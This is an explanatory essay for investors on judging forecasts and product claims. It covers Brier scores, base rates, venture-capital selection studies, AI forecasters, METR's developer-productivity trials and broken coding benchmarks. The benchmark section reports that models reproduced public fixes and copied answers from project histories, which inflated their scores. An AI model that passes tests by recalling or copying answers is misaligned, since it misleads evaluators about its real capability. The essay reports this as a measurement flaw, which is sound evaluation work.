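Ten claims can be enough to reveal severe overconfidence. If each had a 90% chance of coming true and they were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time. Claims about AI agents are seldom independent, so the evidence would usually be weaker. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so we should compare two people only on the same questions.

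The Brier score is a poor guide to rare, very large successes. If one startup in a hundred succeeds, an investor who gives each a 1% chance will score 0.0099 on average. That is almost the same as the 0.0100 scored by an investor who gives them all no chance and would miss every success. Venture investors will learn more from scoring claims about products, costs and customers, because the outcomes are less lopsided and known sooner.

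### Founders who learned to test their ideas

Experiments provide evidence that stating and testing claims changes what founders do. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and Gambardella, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 116 founders in Milan. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines that trial with three new ones in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

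In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to one of two versions of a training course. Both versions had the same instructors and number of sessions, and both taught tools such as customer interviews and surveys. Only one taught founders to state a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them. For example, a London founder who sold electronics thought customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. The founder tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and these sold much better than those advertised as ordinary products.

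Research assistants then phoned the firms about once a month for up to 16 months. About a third of all the firms dropped their projects, and the hypothesis training raised the chance of dropping a project by 9.8 percentage points. It also made founders 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one major change to their product or target customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The 2020 trial had found that trained founders made more of these changes overall, but the later trials did not confirm this.

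Trained firms earned about €7,000 more on average, in a sample where the average firm earned €15,754. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but fragile. One firm earned about €1.49 million, which alone would raise the average of a group of about 380 firms by about €3,900, more than half of the measured effect. Only one of the four trials, in Turin, found a significant effect on revenue on its own.

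Camuffo and colleagues count dropping an idea as a good result because it frees the founder to try something better. But some dropped ideas might have succeeded, and nobody can observe what they would have earned. Although trained founders were more likely to stop, average revenue did not fall, which suggests that they mostly dropped weak ideas. The trials tested the habit of stating and checking hypotheses, so they don't show whether adding probabilities and Brier scores would help further.

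### Prediction markets inside companies

Large companies can collect forecasts from their employees through a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, the traders think the event has about a 30% chance of happening. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines such markets at Google, Ford and a third company, which a 2013 draft of the paper names as Koch Industries.

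At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than forecasts by the company's experts. The typical error was therefore about 13% smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

Google ran prediction markets on more than 60% of its quarterly goals, which had to be measurable. Employees were too optimistic, and were especially likely to bet on a project's success if they or their friends worked on it. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that the optimism was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. But experienced traders bet against the bias, and it had disappeared by the end of the period studied.

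In one case, Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. After seeing the bets, another executive announced changes to the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter. A pessimistic forecast can therefore be most useful when it leads someone to prevent the failure, even though this would make the forecast's Brier score worse.

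The economist Robin Hanson objected that the companies had discontinued their prediction markets, according to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google later started a new one. Managers may think a market is more trouble than it is worth even if it forecasts well. A venture firm has too few people for a market, but its partners can each write down a probability before they discuss a company, so that they don't copy whoever speaks first.

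### AI forecasters

An investor can now get a second opinion from an AI. FutureSearch's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8.

The best live comparison of AI and human forecasters comes from Metaculus, a website where professionals and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. The choice of bots matters, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 points.

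A second, more controversial comparison came in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute acknowledged that its superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust for differences between the questions.

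In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, whereas they normally do so and work in teams. It also pointed out that professionals were well ahead on Metaculus, though that lead has since almost disappeared. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

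Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were mostly copying market prices, since ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market prices forecasters were shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came closest to beating it.

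Dominus also compared how ForecastBench's own baseline models did with and without the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the results use a rescaled Brier score, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. An investor's own claims rarely have a market price, so this is a reason to distrust simple AI forecasts of them. More elaborate systems may depend less on the price.

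The live Metaculus results are better evidence of parity because they don't rely on old human forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a claim from a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, saying "I think they are close now." De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but other people's results support the new view.

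Most of these questions have answers within months, and we know less about how well AI forecasts unusual events years ahead. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, a goal of Alexander's movement. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander rejected the forecasts on the grounds that such systems aren't good at this kind of question, but admitted to doing so the first time they challenged an important belief. An investor could avoid this by deciding how much weight to give an AI's forecast before asking for it.

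### Changing a forecast in public

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) is a useful example of a public update. In it, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes two dated forecasts on which Patel would take an even bet. The first is that by 2028, AI will be able to do the taxes for Patel's small business as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices. The second is that by 2032, AI will learn on the job as easily as a person.

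In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated November 13, 2026, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Much of the evidence for the new forecast came from mathematics, where AI had gone from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argued that AI research would speed up in the same way because its results, like those in mathematics, are easy to check.

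Readers can see the old view, the new view and the reasons for the change. But the headline forecast has a date without a probability, and a claim about "every field" is harder to check than one about a tax return. The progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about learning on the job, the ability Patel had stressed in 2025. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be a video editor. Patel now expects faster AI research to supply the missing ability. New probabilities for the two 2025 claims would show how much this argument had changed Patel's confidence in each.

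Two of Patel's guests disagree in a way that will be easier to score. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, Erdil's Brier score on this claim will be 0.64 and Kokotajlo's will be below 0.25. If it doesn't, Erdil's will be 0.04 and Kokotajlo's will be above 0.25. They would still need to agree on how to tell that AI had passed every expert. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online games shop. People can test that forecast much sooner.

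### Private and published records

Publishing a forecast lets strangers look for mistakes. Within two weeks, Patel was answering critics, one of whom argued that most of the work in improving AI is defining a good measure of progress. Patel replied with possible measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. These are more specific than "superintelligence" and could become resolution criteria.

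A published thesis tells competitors what an investor plans to do, and arguing for it may make the investor more confident than the evidence justifies. Fund managers may publish only the claims that attract money. Companies also have secrets to protect, which is why Google kept some projects out of its internal prediction markets. A private record avoids these problems, but its owner can forget the forecasts that turned out wrong.

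Most investors would probably do best to keep a private record that they can't change unnoticed. They can send each set of claims, including claims about companies they declined, to a colleague or their limited partners on the day they write it, and once a year report how all the claims turned out. They can publish the few claims on which outsiders are likely to know something they don't.

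## Starting from base rates

The investor in the AI agent thesis gave adoption a 60% chance, but that number was invented. A real investor can start from the base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business strategy professor Dan Lovallo used the term "outside view" for making a forecast from the reference class before looking at the details of the case. The inside view starts from those details, such as the plan, the team and the remaining steps.

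In *The outside view*, Collins recounts how Kahneman worked with a group writing a textbook on decision making. Each member privately estimated how long a draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The book took eight years. After the estimates were in, Kahneman asked a curriculum expert in the group how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert rated this team slightly below average. The expert had already known all this a few minutes earlier, but had still given an estimate much like everyone else's.

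### From a reference class to a forecast

Lovallo and Kahneman published a five-step method in 2003, which Collins quotes. The forecaster chooses a reference class and finds out how its outcomes were distributed, including the extremes. Then the forecaster guesses where the new case falls in that distribution, estimates how reliable such guesses are, and moves the guess towards the class average accordingly. If *m* is the class average, *g* is the guess and *r* is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes, the result is

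forecast = *m* + *r*(*g* − *m*)

A forecaster with no skill (*r* = 0) should use the average, and one with perfect skill (*r* = 1) should keep the guess. In Lovallo and Kahneman's example, similar films sell $40 million of tickets on average, a studio executive guesses $95 million for a new one, and *r* is 0.6. The forecast should be $73 million, which is 60% of the way from the average to the guess. They give $62 million because they move 60% of the way from the guess to the average. Their method would make an executive with perfect skill forecast the average.

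The outside view should also widen the forecast's range to match the range of outcomes in the class, as *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains. The textbook group's estimates were all within a year of each other, while outcomes in the class ranged from finishing in seven years to never finishing.

Choosing the reference class is the hardest step. Lovallo and Kahneman describe a manager planning a chemical plant that will use a new process. Other plants built around new processes may be a better guide than the more obvious comparison, plants that make the same chemical, because the novelty may matter more than the product. Similarly, a company selling AI to hospitals could be compared with other AI companies or with other companies that sold hospitals something unfamiliar.

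People can also keep changing the reference class until they like the answer. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo recommends that everyone, including the most senior decision maker, agree on the cases before seeing the result. Software can also choose the cases. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) argues that people choosing by hand tend to pick cases that come to mind easily. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) used an algorithm to find 1,073 firms comparable to Amazon among nearly 110,000 candidates. Such methods need long financial records, which startups don't have.

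### Two reference classes for one startup

Suppose a French software startup has just raised seed money, and its founder forecasts revenue of €2 million in the fifth year. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) gives figures for two reference classes an investor could use.

One reference class is all new companies in industries where venture capitalists invest. Of those founded in 2010, 66% survived for five years. Average revenue after five years was €160,000 if failed companies count as zero, or about €240,000 among survivors. Only the top 1% reached €2.1 million, so by this base rate a founder's forecast of that much revenue has about a 1% chance of coming true.

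The other class is seed-funded startups. Lyonnet and Stern report that French companies which raised seed money and then raised a later round, were acquired or went public had median revenue of about $2 million. That seems to give the founder an even chance. But this group leaves out every seed-funded company that failed, which is the same mistake as judging Gartner's curve by the technologies people remember. Suppose 40% of seed-funded startups get as far as this group, half of those reach €2 million by year five, and none of the others do. The chance is then

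0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

Both classes are defensible. The records for all new companies are nearly complete, but they include many businesses whose founders never meant to grow them. The average new company started with 1.6 employees, and only about a quarter of founders expected to hire within a year. Companies in the seed-funded class look more like this startup, but the base rate for that class depends on a guess of 40%.

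The answers differ mainly because the 20% figure already accounts for the startup's seed round. Going from 1% to 20% raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:4, or about 25 times. So the investor can ask whether seed funding is 25 times as common among companies that reach €2 million as among those that don't. If seed funding is weaker evidence than that, the chance is between 1% and 20%. An investor who starts from 20% and then treats the seed round as a point in the company's favour counts it twice.

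The next step is to adjust for other evidence. Suppose the startup's first customers have all renewed their contracts, and that this is three times as common among companies that reach €2 million. Multiplying the odds by three gives:

| Reference class | Base rate | After the renewals |
|---|---|---|
| All new companies | 1% | 3% |
| Seed-funded startups | 20% | 43% |

If the share price makes sense only with a 60% chance of success, the investor can decline without settling which reference class is better. If a 10% chance is enough, the decision depends on the class. It would then be worth finding out what happened to every company that a few seed funds backed five years ago, including the ones those funds no longer mention.

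### Investors and their own deals

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested the method on private-equity investors, who mostly buy established companies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what seems to be the same experiment. A group at one firm forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its steps and milestones from beginning to end. Their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the deal with categories of similar investments, and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones.

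Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which relies on David Epstein's book *Range*, gives a smaller gap, with investors expecting their own deals to return 50% more than similar ones. They sharply lowered their forecasts when they saw the difference. If they expected a 50% return on their own deals, similar deals would return about 33% in this version and less than 25% in McKinsey's. Neither account includes the number of investors who took part or the number who lowered their forecasts.

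The experiment is good evidence that investors can hold two inconsistent views until someone asks them to compare them. It is weaker evidence that the lower forecasts were more accurate, because neither account includes the deals' eventual returns. A particular deal may deserve a higher forecast than similar ones, but the investor should be able to explain why.

Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenues, which are easier to check. In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo says people compared each film with 40 others using little more than a poster and a short description. When the researchers added these comparisons to the usual data, such as budgets, their forecasts missed by 25% on average. Lovallo offered the method to the head of a studio, who admitted to an average error of about 100%, and said the studio wouldn't have to pay if it didn't help. The studio head declined, saying they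 didn't want there to be evidence that they should have done something different.

Some bad forecasts are useful to the people who make them. *Delusions of Success*, a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article of the same name, argues that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. A person willing to do that could also pick a reference class that makes the project look good, so someone other than the project's champion should choose it.

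### Whether investors make predictable mistakes

Diag Davenport used the same idea to judge investors' choices in a study of 16,054 startups that had been through leading accelerators and incubators, programmes that help new companies get started. Davenport trained a model on companies from 2009–2013 to predict which would succeed, then tested it on those from 2014–2016, according to CXO Advisory's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* (2022).

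About half of the venture capital investments Davenport studied were predictably bad, meaning that their predicted return was lower than that of a readily available alternative. Davenport estimates that these investments cost investors ten percentage points of return, or more than $900 million on $9 billion of investments (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Are some VC investments predictably bad?*). To estimate this, Davenport replaced the weak startups in investors' portfolios with ordinary shares or bonds (Chicago Booth Review, *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, 2022).

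Davenport suggests that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds, such as where they studied, but calls the evidence for this only "suggestive." It is an easy mistake to make. In Lyonnet and Stern's French data, 6% of founders had attended elite schools. Suppose they also founded 30% of the companies in the top 1%. The chance that an elite graduate's company reaches the top 1% is then

(0.30 × 0.01) / 0.06 = 0.05

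That is five times the average, so the degree is real evidence. But 95% of these graduates' companies fall short, which is easy to forget because so many famous founders went to the same few schools.

Lyonnet and Stern found this pattern in data on 121,936 new companies, most of which never received venture capital. They trained their model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on those founded in 2010. Venture capitalists had some skill, since the median company they backed ranked above 83% of all companies on the model's predicted chance of being acquired or going public. But they gave some traits too much weight. Graduates of elite schools were about three times as likely to get funding as their predicted success justified, founders in Paris twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely.

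Lyonnet and Stern trained their main model to predict revenue at age five, which tax records show for nearly every company. They could not use investors' returns, because nobody can observe what an investor would have earned on a company it turned down. Acquisitions and stock market listings were also unsuitable. Venture capitalists help their own companies achieve these, so a model trained on such outcomes would learn to find the companies investors already liked.

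Lyonnet and Stern estimate that if investors had dropped the half of their companies predicted to do worst, their average return multiple would have been 40% higher. This figure is less certain than the finding about founders because it relies on returns estimated from revenue. The estimate assumes that every company in an industry sold for the same multiple of its revenue and offered investors similar terms. The gain would be smaller if the companies predicted to do better would have cost more.

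Jang and Kaplan (2025) criticise both studies in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*. Lyonnet and Stern don't know which companies investors considered, and some of the best ones may not have wanted venture capital. Davenport's study may have a worse problem. Its data came from PitchBook, a commercial database that shows current information about companies, not what investors knew when they decided. For example, a founder may hold several board seats today because the company succeeded, so a model that uses those seats would seem to predict the success when it was partly using information that resulted from it.

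Jang and Kaplan avoided this problem by using the records that one small Chicago venture firm kept as it made its decisions. The firm considered more than 8,000 young companies, studied 366 closely and invested in 114. Among those in its home region, the Midwest, the shares that raised large amounts of venture capital were:

| | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
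| Not studied closely | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Studied and declined | 61% | 15% | 5% |
| Backed | 88% | 32% | 13% |

The firm could evidently tell better companies from worse ones, although its own money and support may explain part of the result in the last row. Its scores for founding teams predicted which companies would raise $1 million, but not which would raise $10 million. The $1 million result may be partly circular, because other investors also like impressive founders and supply much of that money. The firm's product scores were better at predicting larger amounts.

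The claim that investors overrate founders has held up fairly well, with some support from three data sets. Davenport's estimate that half of investments are predictably bad has not had a comparable test. Money raised is an imperfect measure of success in Jang and Kaplan's study, because one company that raised less than $1 million sold for almost 70 times what the firm had invested.

A model that finds neglected companies may also stop working once many investors use it. Suppose a stake that costs €1 million is worth €3 million on average, because most investors overlook the founder. If rivals with the same model bid the price up to €2 million, the return falls from three times the investment to one and a half. Founders could also learn which traits raise the model's score and change how they describe themselves. A 2023 study by Bonelli, cited by Lyonnet and Stern, found that venture firms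 that rely on data were better at avoiding failures but less likely to find the very large successes, which matter most to many funds.

Limited partners can use base rates to judge the investors themselves. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people at American venture firms. Fewer than 40% of those who had made any investments were ever credited with a successful one, and 5% of venture capitalists produced 90% of the profits. A new manager who promises to be in that 5% needs to offer good evidence.

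### When a technology has no precedent

A founder may object that base rates are useless for something truly new, because an average of past companies doesn't apply to a company that can do what none of them could. The objection matters in venture capital because investors are looking for exceptions. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recommends the outside view but acknowledges that it may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unusual projects.

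However, a company with a new technology still has to hire people, make things and sell them. In the 1970s the music company EMI entered the medical market with the CT scanner, which its researcher Godfrey Hounsfield had developed. The scanner was a great success and won Hounsfield a Nobel Prize, but EMI lost money and left the market after companies such as Siemens, which already had sales networks, caught up. Lovallo suggests that EMI should have looked at how other newcomers to medical devices had done with new technologies, and says their chance of success was quite low. The example shows that a company can judge an unprecedented machine correctly and still misjudge a fairly ordinary business problem. It doesn't show that the method would usually work, because Lovallo chose it knowing how it ended.

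An investor can therefore split a thesis into parts, as in the AI agent example, and look for a separate class for each:

| Part of the thesis | Possible reference class | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How long a hospital takes to buy | The same hospitals' earlier purchases of software at a similar price | Hospitals may have a faster process for AI |
| When a new device will ship | First products from companies new to manufacturing | The device may use mostly existing parts |
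| How many users stay | Apps with a similar purpose and price | Curiosity may bring in unusual early users |
| How long high profits last | Earlier innovations in the same industry | One company may control something rivals can't copy |
| What AI will be able to do in 2029 | None with a stable record | |

Base rates from similar cases can change a plan a great deal. Suppose a startup has enough money for 18 months, and its founder expects each hospital sale to take three months. If similar sales have taken nine months, the company has time to learn from two rounds of selling instead of six, and it probably needs more money before it starts.

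Construction has especially good records. Collins cites research by Bent Flyvbjerg, who found that cost forecasts were typically off by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. An AI company planning a data centre should look for comparable figures for data centres, and it has no reason to assume its own project will finish on budget.

Forecasters can often find precedents for profits too. In the McKinsey interview, the consultant Tim Koller describes an expert who predicted that driverless technology would raise carmakers' profits from $1,000–2,000 a car to $30,000. Koller suggests checking how earlier innovations in the car industry affected profits, and whether even the first companies to introduce them kept the gains after competitors copied them.

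A single comparison, such as "AI is the new electricity," is not a reference class, because one case can't show how often things turn out that way. GreaterWrong's *inside outside view* lists an essay in which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people now use "outside view" for so many things that they should replace it with more precise terms. An investor who hears "outside view" should ask for the list of cases it is based on.

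### Forecasting what AI will be able to do

AI capability is the hardest part of a thesis to forecast from base rates. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had gone about 166 years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. A standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in *n* attempts is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives

1 / (*n* + 2) = 1 / 168 ≈ 0.6%

for the next year. Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude that November. One surprise doesn't show that the method was bad, but the 166 years recorded what people could do without capable AI, and that was about to change. A forecaster could instead have treated the problem as one more mathematics test for AI, and AI had been passing such tests quickly. This would have given a much higher chance. Nobody could be sure in January which comparison was better, because that depended on how good AI was about to become.

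The recent trend is probably a better place to start. Extending current trends did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But a trend is the history of one thing, so we can't learn from it how often similar trends continue. It's also a poor guide to when a capability will become a business, as the missed dates for driverless cars showed.

An investor can still make progress without a good forecast of AI capability. In the AI agent thesis, the chances of the cost, adoption and profit claims were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the investor looks up how often companies have replaced most of their software within three years, and lowers the adoption figure to 0.2. The chance that the whole thesis is right then depends on capability as follows:

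Even chance of capable agents: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.035

Capable agents certain: 1 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07

Even if the investor were certain about the technology, the thesis would have only a 7% chance of being right, well below the 17% it had before the investor checked the base rate for adoption. The 7% may be too low, because very capable agents might spread much faster than any earlier software did. The investor should also find out how quickly companies that started using agents in the past year have cancelled their older programs, because those figures already reflect the new technology.

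## Testing claims about what a product does

Base rates describe how similar products did. An investor or buyer who wants to know whether a particular product works needs evidence about the product itself, and most of that evidence comes from the company selling it.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The table lists five common kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
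|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task is beyond the product | The company showed its best attempt, or people secretly did the work |
| Testimonial | Nobody outside the company likes it | The customer is unusual, or misjudges the benefit |
| Benchmark | It succeeds only on examples its maker picked | The buyer's tasks are different, or the AI has seen the answers |
| Pilot | It fails on the buyer's own work | The work would have gone just as well without it |
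| Randomised trial | Its users had better skills or easier tasks to begin with | The result does not apply elsewhere, or to later versions |

Suppose a product completes a task correctly only 20% of the time. A company that records ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show investors:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A buyer can avoid this problem by bringing a task the company has not seen and watching the product's first attempt. The ranking is only rough, because a trial with ten tasks may be less informative than a careful pilot with a thousand.

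The difference between a pilot and a randomised trial matters most when people choose whether to use the product. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) provides both kinds of evidence about coding agents, which write and run code. Social scientists who had already adopted them produced more research than those who had not, but the adopters may have been more productive researchers to begin with. Anthropic then recruited people who had not adopted them and gave 400, chosen at random, its own agent, Claude Code, for two months. Six months after the trial began, this group had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

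Six months is a short time to finish a paper. The trial also probably understates what regular use does, because AI use differed little between the groups. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group. Still, the disappointing result is more credible because it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials of AI tools, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then effectively flipped a coin to decide whether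 the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers had to define each task before the coin flip. Otherwise AI might have seemed to raise their output merely because they split the work into smaller pieces or wrote longer code.

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

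The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. However, they misjudged how much AI would help them.

Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left less for AI to add.

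Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. But after the paper appeared, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience, and including that person reduces the gain to roughly zero.

The sample of tasks may also have been biased against AI. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

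People cited the trial for much longer. In January 2026, Fortune republished its July 2025 article about it, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026). The article described the AI tools as brand new to the participants, although 93% had used language models before. The trial measured how early-2025 models affected people working on code they knew extremely well, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

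### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained why they did not trust the results:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
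| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

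Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. It saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Some people online nevertheless presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026). As with the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, people repeated the number without the researchers' reasons for doubting it.

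The refusals show that developers valued AI, but not how much time it saved. AI slowed developers down on average in the first trial, yet 69% of them kept using Cursor afterward. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a benefit even if the work takes longer.

In May 2026 METR published a survey that asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but gains nothing if the dashboard was not worth an hour of work.

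Even the lower figures may be too high. Of the people METR emailed, only about 2% replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

A buyer should therefore treat users' estimates of their own gains as weak evidence. But the best direct comparison of such estimates with measured results still comes from 16 people in early 2025, and we don't know whether users are still wrong by as much. A buyer should also ask when an AI study was done and which models it used, because its findings can be out of date before most people hear of them.

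METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone tried to make the same program run faster, using either a newer or an older Claude model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and the task had a clear numerical score, which most work lacks.

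### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark gives every product the same tasks, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing products. But it gets less useful as AI improves. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software problems from public projects. An AI has to change the code so that it passes tests the AI cannot see. In six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

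OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%:

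(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 0.84

These faults matter little when the best model scores 20%, but they matter a great deal when it scores 80%.

The problems and their solutions were also on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or better recall of the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

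OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If so, only about 70% are sound, and a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

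The models did improve, but the faults make it hard to tell how much. New benchmarks can measure that for a while.

Even a sound benchmark may not predict how useful a product is at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. A model that falls short of that standard can still save time.

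A US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and many developers had to go back to an older model. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the amount of work projects accepted from these developers barely changed, although adopting a coding agent in the first place had made a much larger difference. That period may be too short to show the full effect, but the result gives buyers a reason not to assume that a model with a higher score will get more work done.

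### How to run a trial

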